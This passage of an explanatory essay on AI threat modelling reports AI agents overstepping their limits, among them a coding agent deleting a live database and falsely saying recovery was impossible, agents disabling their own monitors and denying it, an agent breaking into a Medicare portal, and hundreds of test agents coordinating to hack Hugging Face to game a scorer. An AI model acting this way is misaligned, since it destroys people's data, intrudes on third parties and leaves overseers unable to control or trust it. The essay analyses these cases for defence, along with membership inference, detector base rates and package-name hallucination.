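The case also favours joint analysis because the same fault produced mostly errors and occasionally leaks. If 50 mix-ups ended in an error for each one that displayed somebody else's data, the error log would contain 50 warnings per leak. Reliability engineers would probably notice the rise in errors first, but they might treat it as an ordinary outage unless a security specialist had told them that the fault could also leak data.

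### How often errors cause breaches

Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes an annual report on data breaches based on records from almost a hundred contributors. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to errors, compared with 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in 2024. The 2026 edition covers October 2024 to November 2025. The full report gives the share as "nearly 9%" in one passage, but its counts, 1,750 of 22,624 breaches, come to 7.7%.

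Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". The 8% therefore leaves out an open database if nobody can confirm that an outsider saw the data. It also covers much more than settings, since the most common errors were sending data to the wrong recipient, misconfiguration and losing things. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" to mean putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. The DeepSeek database fits that definition well, but a coding assistant with a high temperature would not.

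The falling share of breaches caused by errors doesn't show that people are making fewer mistakes. Verizon says such breaches were slightly more frequent than in the previous year, presumably in absolute numbers, since the total number of breaches in the data also grew. The share varies by region and industry. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa it was 14%, down from 19%, Computer Weekly reports. In healthcare, errors have been among the three most common patterns for as long as Verizon has kept track.

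The figure probably understates how much bad settings matter. Insiders caused every breach classified as an error in the data, so a breach in which a criminal exploits an insider's bad setting must be counted in another category. Verizon says a good number of the cloud breaches that made news in 2025 resulted from insecure authentication or from users and service accounts with more access than they needed.

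The same report examines 176 techniques that attackers use to steal credentials or gain higher privileges. Better configuration helps against about a third of them, tighter control of privileges against about 65%, and software patches against only about a tenth. These are shares of known techniques, not actual attacks, but they suggest that even a team interested only in attackers has good reason to spend time on settings.

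The error category doesn't include every breach without hostile intent. A further 3% of breaches involve insiders who misuse their access, and the most common motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. The report's headline finding that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability describes only how attackers get in. It excludes errors and misuse, so readers can't use it to compare attacks with accidents.

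Verizon describes incidents in the same terms whatever their cause. Error is one of its seven types of "threat action", and an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat pocket is a "threat actor". Security teams that plan with Verizon's figures are therefore already using records that include accidents.

### Settings that slow a system down

Availability is a security property, so a setting can be a security matter even if it exposes no data. The CVE Program lists a decrease in availability among its examples of a security impact. According to Verizon, many of the outages that made news in the past year were accidents, not attacks.

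Suppose a hospital sets no limit on the length of its chatbot's replies. A normal reply has 300 words, but one user asks for a translation of a 30,000-word manual, which takes roughly as much computing as 100 normal replies. Twenty such requests would use as much as 2,000 normal ones, which could be a whole day's traffic. Doctors could cause this by accident, or an attacker could do it deliberately every day, and a limit on reply length would help in both cases. Under the CVE rules, a brute-force flood of requests should not count as a vulnerability, but a product's lack of common defences against such a flood may.

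Other slowdowns don't need a security team. If a nightly backup makes each reply half a second slower, the reliability engineers can deal with it alone, provided that no outsider can trigger the delay and no patient is worse off. Starting the analysis from the losses the hospital wants to prevent keeps such settings out of it. If the hospital decides that the chatbot must never be down for more than ten minutes while the emergency department is using it, the shared analysis should include any setting that could cause such an outage, but not the backup.

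Even when everyone agrees that a setting is a security matter, the security team may not know the right value. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts, compared with about a month for missing or faulty multi-factor authentication. It says one reason is that cloud permissions are so detailed that staff can hardly judge which ones are excessive in the time they have. The security team knows what a thief could do with access to files that a training pipeline doesn't need, but it may have to ask the engineers who run the pipeline which files those are.

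## Weak requirements and AI agents that exceed their task

When a model only writes text, a person usually reads its answer before acting on it, so a vague requirement does limited harm. An AI agent can act on its own answer. Suppose a hospital's scan server is nearly full. If a chatbot suggests deleting the oldest scans, an administrator can refuse. An agent with the administrator's account and an instruction to "free up space" may delete them within seconds.

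Three gaps make it possible for the agent to delete patients' records while freeing space on the server. Nobody stated that it must never delete them. Its account can delete any file on the server, although the task needs access only to temporary files. And no rule requires the agent to stop and ask if clearing the temporary files doesn't free enough space.

Closing any one of these gaps could save the scans, but some fixes are more dependable than others. A prohibition helps only if somebody thought of the danger and the agent obeys. Limiting the account's permissions works even if the agent ignores its instructions, but limits that are too tight stop the agent from doing its job. A rule about when the agent must ask for approval can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but people stop reading requests that arrive too often. If an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and asks about all of them,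 its user will soon approve them without looking. If it asks only about the 2% that can't be undone, the user has ten requests a day to read.

OWASP covers the second and third gaps in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The entry on "excessive agency" lists three root causes: tools that can do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and freedom to take serious actions without a person's approval. The entry applies whatever made the model go wrong, whether a prompt injection or an innocent but badly worded request. OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, has entries for misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and rogue agents. A general list can't fill the first gap, because only the people who run a system know what an agent must never do to it.

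### Agents working for their own users

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the country on cybersecurity, warned the public about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved this and that the assistant couldn't reverse it.

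The missing requirement was to follow the gym's rules and leave other people's bookings alone. Few users would think to write that down, because a human assistant would assume it. The gym also had a permission problem, since its system evidently let one customer's software change another customer's place. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) explains that ASD had warned that agents may find loopholes that meet a stated objective but conflict with what the user wanted. ASD, a national security agency, therefore treated a badly specified task as part of its remit even though nobody had attacked anything.

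The requirements were much clearer in a case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on changes. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and SFist (2025) reports another rule that the agent should show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered over 1,190 companies and more than 1,200 executives.

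Lemkin had therefore given the agent both a prohibition and a rule about asking permission, but only as text. The platform lacked a requirement that the agent's account be unable to change live data during a freeze. It is hard to blame Lemkin's wording for the loss, because the agent disobeyed his instructions and nothing outside the agent enforced them.

The agent also told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes. A restore button that the user controls is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what happened. The agent said it had "panicked", but a model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is accurate, so an investigator should rely on the record of commands.

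On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two more cases from internal coding work, reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have counted the alerts as messages. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't removed it.

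Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the harm was a loss of oversight and that OpenAI did not rank the cases among its most severe. Both agents evidently had enough access to change the systems monitoring them. The requirement that an agent never alter its own monitoring is easy to state, and OpenAI could enforce it by putting the monitor where the agent's account can't reach it. That would have prevented the changes in both cases, whatever the agents were trying to do.

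OpenAI says it hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. A security team whose threat model covered only deliberate acts couldn't yet say whether these two belonged in it.

### The Medicare portal

In the gym, Replit and monitoring cases, the agent had been given access to the system it damaged. In June 2026, however, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a system where it had no account. It first failed to obtain non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

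The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had internet access, and a flaw in the portal let it in. OpenAI said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything.

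A person researching medical spending would know to use only published figures. OpenAI needed to state that limit, and to restrict which sites the agent could reach in case it ignored the limit. OpenAI also needed a rule for what the agent should do when the institute refused access. Stopping and reporting the refusal would have lost little, since the user could then have asked the institute for the data.

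Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government described a hack. Both descriptions are fair. Services Australia had a flaw that any outsider might have used, so an attack-only threat model of the portal should have covered it. But an attack-only threat model at OpenAI might have missed the case, because no outsider attacked OpenAI.

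### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case to classify took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

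METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

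The agents' instructions did limit them to the specified flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. But some tasks were impossible to complete that way. The test's creators put the share at 30–40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

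Several requirements could have helped, including that OpenAI check that each task had a solution before using it and that agents stop and report when they were stuck. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up, and that the longer an agent was allowed to reason, the more likely it was to use the message board.

Training had probably encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator rights over its own environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI had also had problems with an earlier model designed to work alone for very long periods. In a statement quoted in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the company says it paused access to that model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed.

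OpenAI says the agents tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce passing answers, but they expected the scorer to check their records and disqualify them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer didn't perform.

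METR's account has limits. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warn that the agents made errors and could have presented a misleading picture. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any important redaction. The main facts appear in both companies' accounts, but the finer claims about motive are less certain.

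Hugging Face treated the event as an intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company first announced a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents powered by an unknown model, and that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Its defenders had already locked the agents out by then, which didn't require knowing whether a criminal gang or a failed test had sent them.

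At OpenAI, knowing the source of suspicious activity may have done harm. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. They would presumably have taken the same activity more seriously if it had come from an outsider.

A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded and took down an internal service that supplied software packages. That looked like a reliability failure, but the investigation found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its incident response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the message board, and agents had built a new one by the next day. As in the ChatGPT exposure, the reliability problem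 was easier to notice than the security problem behind it.

### A component, an insider or a threat actor

A team that wants to prevent another such case has to decide whether to treat an agent as a component that sometimes fails, an employee whom nobody fully trusts, or a potential attacker. Each choice suggests different controls.

| How the team models the agent | Controls this suggests | What it can miss |
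| --- | --- | --- |
| A faulty component | Check that tasks are solvable, retrain the model, measure failure rates, keep backups | The agent may look for a way around a control |
| An untrusted insider | Narrow the account, require approval for serious actions, keep logs that the agent can't edit | Many copies may misbehave together, and an agent may harm systems outside the organisation |
| A potential threat actor | Isolate the agent, withhold anything an attacker shouldn't have, check its outputs | Why the agent misbehaved, and mistakes it makes with access it needs |

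Treating the agent as a faulty component directs attention to causes the developer can fix. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding agents for taking control of their surroundings. Better instructions also help. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and supporting software from its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99%.

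This is a large reduction, but it may not be enough on its own. Suppose a company launches 20,000 agents and 4% of them, or 800, would overstep. A hundredfold reduction leaves an average of eight. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one oversteps is still over 99.9%, and one may be enough if it can share what it finds. An average failure rate is a poor guide here for the same reason it is a poor guide to attackers.

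The insider model handles this better because it limits what any one agent can do. In Help Net Security's *AI isn’t one system, and your threat model shouldn’t be either*, Naor Penso, the security chief at the chip company Cerebras, compares a threat model to ordinary business controls. No car dealership would let a new salesperson approve an 80% discount. That limit works against both a thief and a beginner who misread the price list. Penso also recommends watching the pattern of an agent's tool calls, since a change in their frequency or order can indicate misuse, confusion or an attempt to gain more access.

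Fear of losing a job or going to prison deters many human insiders, but there is little reason to expect it to deter an agent. A company also rarely has to worry that hundreds of employees will turn on it in the same afternoon. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack on Hugging Face took off, and over 90% quickly joined in. If copies of a model behave this similarly, having one copy approve another's actions may add little protection.

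*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, goes further with a method called Models-As-Threat-Actors. A team lists everything the model can reach and asks what an attacker in the model's position could do with it. The team then removes any access it wouldn't give an attacker. For example, if a hospital's chatbot can read every patient's file but each patient can see only their own, the team should assume a patient can get the other files through the chatbot.

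Under this method, designers can't rely on a model to restrain itself, because its behaviour is probabilistic. nccdavid accepts "watchdog" models, which check another model's behaviour, as an extra layer but not as the main defence. OpenAI is more optimistic about them. Its coding product can use a second model to review actions that need special permission, and then block a risky one or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the break-in, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. This is useful evidence, but the agents hadn't faced the reviewer, so they had no chance to look for its blind spots.

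Most of the attacks in NCC Group's analysis start with an outsider who feeds the model hostile text. Its entry on excessive agency concerns attackers who exploit a model's broad access, so it is narrower than OWASP's entry of the same name. But the design rule doesn't depend on an outsider. A team that applied it to Lemkin's project would have asked what an attacker could do with the agent's account, seen that an attacker could delete the live database, and given the agent a copy to work on.

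Taken literally, the rule would also make many agents useless. A refund agent has to be able to issue refunds, and no shop would give a thief that power. The shop has to grant the access and limit the damage, and the insider model is better suited to this. Treating the agent as a threat actor also doesn't explain why it misbehaved. The cause matters because a company can retrain its own agent or give it easier tasks, which it can't do with an outside attacker, and these may be among its cheapest remedies.

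For most agents, the insider model is probably the best starting point, because it covers both honest mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour without requiring anyone to tell them apart. It also fits the Australian advice in ASD (2026), which recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and do alone, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to halt an agent while it is working. The stricter threat-actor rule makes sense for agents that read text from strangers or have strong hacking skills. Fixing the agent as a component is always worthwhile, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

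### Whether an agent can be an adversary

No person or group meant to harm Hugging Face. If only people can be adversaries, OpenAI's side of the event was a reliability failure, and an attack-only threat model at OpenAI would leave it out. Under the same definition, Hugging Face would not know whether it had been attacked until OpenAI's announcement.

In comments collected by Scimex, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the system developed a motive of its own. The system had a difficult task and fewer restrictions than usual, and it pursued the task further than anyone intended.

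But the agents did more than malfunction. METR reports that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish deliberate faults from malicious ones, and their category of deliberate but non-malicious faults roughly fits. An engineer who disables a safety check to save time acts deliberately without wanting to hurt anyone, and the agents seem to have treated Hugging Face's security similarly.

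The comparison with a careless engineer may be too generous to the agent. Most burglars want money and have no particular wish to upset the homeowner, but a burglary is still not an accident, because they enter on purpose without permission. An agent's lack of ill will is likewise a poor reason to leave it out of a threat model.

A more useful definition would depend on whether the agent searches for ways past a control, rather than on ill will. The agents at OpenAI did this for days, trying another approach when a defence stopped them. Engineers therefore need the methods they would use against an attacker, whether or not "intent" is the right word for what drives a language model.

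Defenders of an attack-only scope could adopt this definition and keep most of their position. They could also point out that a hostile outsider might exploit the same weakness. Agents on the message board accepted assignments from other agents, so anyone who could post there might have been able to direct them. Either reply brings the Hugging Face case within an attack-only threat model.

They work less well for the smaller cases. The Replit agent ran a command that its account allowed, and nothing in the reports suggests that it searched for a way past the freeze. The agent that switched off security alerts may have been evading oversight or may have misunderstood an instruction about chat messages, and OpenAI can't say which. Penso argues that the line between expected and malicious behaviour is hard to draw for language models in general, because the same prompt can produce different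 responses.

The same model may also be a safe component or an adversary, depending on its task. An agent might solve a problem and stop, but start probing the network if it has several days to work on a problem that is impossible. A team can't sort its agents into the two categories before launch because it doesn't know, as OpenAI didn't, which tasks will turn out to be impossible.

OpenAI has changed how it handles such events. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers want, largely as a research question. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a traditional security incident instead. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's technical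 report adds that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can require several specialist teams. The company is now centralising its response so that each incident has a clear owner. An alert like the one on 27 June should then reach someone who can stop a test without first deciding whether the company is under attack.

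## How statistical errors become security weaknesses

Some mistakes in sampling or training help attackers. A model may reveal whose records it was trained on, a defence may raise so many false alarms that nobody notices the real ones, or a model may repeat an error so regularly that an attacker can prepare for it. An AI agent that keeps looking for a way past a control behaves enough like an attacker to interest a security team, but a team with an attack-only scope would normally leave sampling and training mistakes to statisticians.

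### Overfitting and leaked records

Overfitting can help an attacker who can query a model infer whether a particular record was in its training data, which is called membership inference. If the model performs unusually well on a patient's record, that record is more likely to have been in the training data. The attack does most harm when the people in the data have something sensitive in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, correctly guessing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

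*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) quantifies how much overfitting helps an attacker. In its set-up, a coin flip decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training data or a new one from the same population. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect guessing.

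Their simplest attack uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is and that can't exceed some maximum *B*. The attacker calls a record "new" with probability loss/*B*, and otherwise calls it a training record. New records have a higher average loss, so the attacker calls them "new" more often. The advantage is the difference between the two rates:

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / *B*

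The difference in brackets is the generalisation gap, which engineers often measure anyway to check a model's quality.

For a model that sorts scans into normal and abnormal, the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so *B* is 1. Suppose the model gets 100% of its training scans right and 85% of new ones. The gap is 0.15, and so is the attacker's advantage. The attacker guesses that a scan was in the training data whenever the model gets it right. The attacker is then correct about all the training scans and 15% of the new ones, or 57.5% of the time if there are equal numbers of each.

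That is not much better than a coin flip, and real conditions may be harder for the attacker. Suppose the attacker has scans from all 100,000 people in a town, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The attack would pick out those 1,000 along with 84,150 other people, so only 1.2% of its picks would be right, compared with 1% for random picks. But this attack is crude and uses only a single answer, so a more sophisticated one may do better. The gap is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could learn.

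Yeom and colleagues also proved that overfitting is sufficient for this kind of leak but not necessary. In their proof, malicious training software plants a secret signal for each record. The model still works about as well on new cases, but anyone with the secret keys can test whether a record was in the training data. An attack-only threat model would cover this case because someone sabotaged the software.

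Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, found a similar problem that arises without a saboteur. Very large models can memorise their training data and still predict new cases well. For a simple type of model, they proved that membership inference gets easier as the number of parameters grows. In the same setting, stronger regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, also made the attack easier. A reliability team may therefore improve a model's test results without fixing the privacy leak.

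Differential privacy limits the leak directly by adding randomness during training, so that no single record can change the model much. Its strictness depends on a number ε, and Yeom and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1. If ε is 0.1, no membership attack can be right more than 55.3% of the time in the coin-flip set-up. If ε is 1, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

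Language models usually reveal less about any one document, because developers train them on enormous datasets and often use each document only once. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on over 4,000 models trained for the study. It measured success by the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training document above a random new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC was below 0.7 for every size of model. When one model was trained for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

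Repeated copies have a similar effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They flipped a coin to decide which document from each of 7,814 similar pairs to include. Their preplanned attack identified 3.8% of the documents included once, while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out, even with a better comparison model than any real attacker would have. With repeated research papers, the attack began to identify most of them somewhere between four and eight copies.

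An attacker can also combine weak evidence from many documents. With a good comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect four times out of five that a model had been trained on a collection. An attacker might therefore be able to detect that a model was trained on a clinic's letters, even if no single letter provides enough evidence.

These experiments used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may differ for the much larger models that companies sell. They still suggest that a privacy review should check for two ordinary mistakes, training for too many passes and leaving duplicates in the data. Both can happen without an attacker, and a reliability engineer is likely to be the first to notice them. A leak of this kind doesn't mean that the model will reproduce the document. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack scored highest, 713 were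 in the training data, but the researchers had no realistic chance of getting the model to reproduce any of them.

### A detector that mostly raises false alarms

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital screens a million network events a day, and one in 10,000 is an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal events will catch 99 of the 100 attacks, but it will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal events. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

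In general, if a share *b* of events are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

(catch rate × *b*) / (catch rate × *b* + false alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

The share *b* is the base rate, and ignoring it is called the base-rate fallacy. The next table applies the formula to the same detector at four base rates.

| Share of events that are attacks | Alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
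| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 19,800 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,980 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,098 | 1% |

A team that tests the detector on equal numbers of attacks and normal events would see only the top row. If the hospital's staff can check 500 alarms a day, they will look at about 5% of them and find about five of the 100 attacks, even though the detector catches 99%. Staff may also stop checking alarms, and the Berryville list of risks includes false alarms that teach users to ignore a system.

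*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) looked for the base-rate fallacy and nine other pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. At least 90% had some sampling bias, meaning the data didn't represent the real problem well, and 73% had some data snooping, in which a model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls they contained. The base-rate fallacy was among the rarer pitfalls, with a clear case in 10% of the papers, but 77% of the papers' authors who responded to a survey agreed that it is frequent in the field.

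They also repeated some published experiments to see how much the pitfalls matter. Researchers who build malware detectors for Android phones often collect harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores. A detector trained on such a mixture caught 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%, so it missed about four times as many malicious apps. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

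One of the five features that most strongly suggested a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. Because of a mistake in how the researchers collected the apps, the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. An attacker who discovered this could presumably make malware look safer by adding the address to it.

Another experiment tested network intrusion detection. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a complicated neural network caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic, while a simple rule that counted packets every ten seconds caught 99.6%. The rule did well because the simulated attack was very noisy, and a quieter attacker might get past both.

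The study is limited because Arp and colleagues chose the papers themselves, and a pitfall in a research paper doesn't show that a company's product has the same fault. However, reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear. The list of pitfalls also includes "inappropriate threat model", which means failing to consider attacks on the learning system itself. More than half of the papers had this pitfall to some degree. Arp and colleagues therefore treat ignoring attackers and choosing a poor sample as the same general kind of mistake, which fits joint analysis better than a strict division of labour.

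Later work suggests that the problem persists with language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. All of them had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. One pitfall is cutting off long inputs. In the *Chasing Shadows* case study, about 49% of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a common input limit for vulnerability detectors. A detector with that limit can miss a flaw that comes later in the code.

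The base-rate problem also affects tools that monitor AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a related problem in filters for prompt injection. A filter that scored over 0.98 out of 1 on a standard test blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the filter probably blocks a smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary use.

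A detector that often raises false alarms can still be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of fraudulent calls and interrupts 1% of honest ones. If one call in 1,000 is fraudulent, only 8.3% of the interruptions are justified. That may be fine if the interruption is a quick call back before a large bank transfer, but not if it blocks routine calls. A security team therefore needs to know both the statistics and how disruptive an alarm is to judge whether the defence works.

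A threat model that covers only attacks should still include statistical errors that stop a countermeasure from working, because a failed countermeasure is a security problem. But the people who can spot these errors may be statisticians the team didn't invite.

### Package names that attackers can predict

MITRE's example of a coding assistant that invents package names describes an attack now called slopsquatting. The number of people an attacker can reach this way depends on how often a model invents package names and how often it repeats the same ones.

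Suppose 1,000 programmers ask similar questions and the assistant invents a package in 5% of its answers. If it always invents the same name, an attacker who registers that name can reach 50 programmers. If it chooses at random from 10,000 invented names, one registration will reach 0.005 programmers on average. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a reliability report that gives only the rate would not show the difference.

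Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names and how often they repeat the same ones. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from the installation commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. Then they checked the names against PyPI and npm, the main public registries for the two languages.

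The models generated 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of these referred to packages that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Spracklen and colleagues then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can therefore run the prompts first and register only the names that recur, much as an attacker can search for the one request that makes a chatbot respond harmfully instead of waiting for it to come up.

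The attack can reach people. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models often invented. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems.

Newer commercial models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist, about the same as for the best models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. A search on that scale would cost the attacker about $1,160.

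Smaller models still invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The rate fell to 11.5% when the models could retrieve relevant information before answering.

Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect users once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of the 823 package names that coding models suggested. About half of the flagged names didn't exist. The rest existed but had suspicious descriptions or closely resembled better-known packages. Some of those may be harmless, but a check for existence alone would have let them all through.

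So far, few people seem to have exploited the opportunity. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 package names that models had invented, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. A team that waited for a long record of attacks would have had little reason to act, even though the weakness was easy to measure.

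### A bad forecast that nobody can exploit

Other statistical errors cost money without helping an attacker. Suppose a hospital canteen predicts its sandwich sales with a badly calibrated model, meaning that the model's probabilities don't match how often events happen. The model gives a 50% chance of selling more than 200 sandwiches on a given day, when the true chance is 10%. The canteen therefore makes 40 too many every day and throws them away. At $2 each, this costs $29,200 a year.

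Nobody outside the canteen sees the forecast or can change it. A thief who learned about the error would gain at most some free sandwiches. The error leaks no private data, and lunch is still available. The reliability team can recalibrate the model without asking a security specialist.

The canteen's calibration error is harmless to security only because of how the hospital uses the model. If the sandwich supplier provided the sales figures, it could inflate them to get larger orders. If the hospital used the same model to stock an emergency drug, an underestimate of demand could leave patients without treatment, and someone who could influence the forecast could cause a shortage deliberately.

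Equally, errors that do harm in a security tool may be only a nuisance elsewhere. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines tools that look for invented references in research papers. If 2% of references are invented, about 24 of every 25 references that one tool flags are genuine. The intrusion detector has the same base-rate problem. These false alarms waste editors' time, and an author who invents references may escape notice, but most journals would reasonably call this a quality problem.

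### Who would decide what is exploitable

A rule could separate the canteen case from the others. Whoever finds a statistical error asks whether someone could predict, observe or trigger it, and whether that person could then cause a loss the organisation wants to prevent. The error goes to the security team unless the answer to either question is no.

| Error | What someone could do with it | Does security need to know? |
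| --- | --- | --- |
| A model is much more accurate on its training records | Test whether a person's record was in the data | Yes, if being in the data is sensitive |
| About 1% of a detector's alarms are real | Attack while staff are busy with false alarms | Yes |
| A coding assistant keeps inventing the same package | Publish malicious code under that name | Yes, if outsiders can register it |
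| A canteen forecast is too high | Nothing useful | No |

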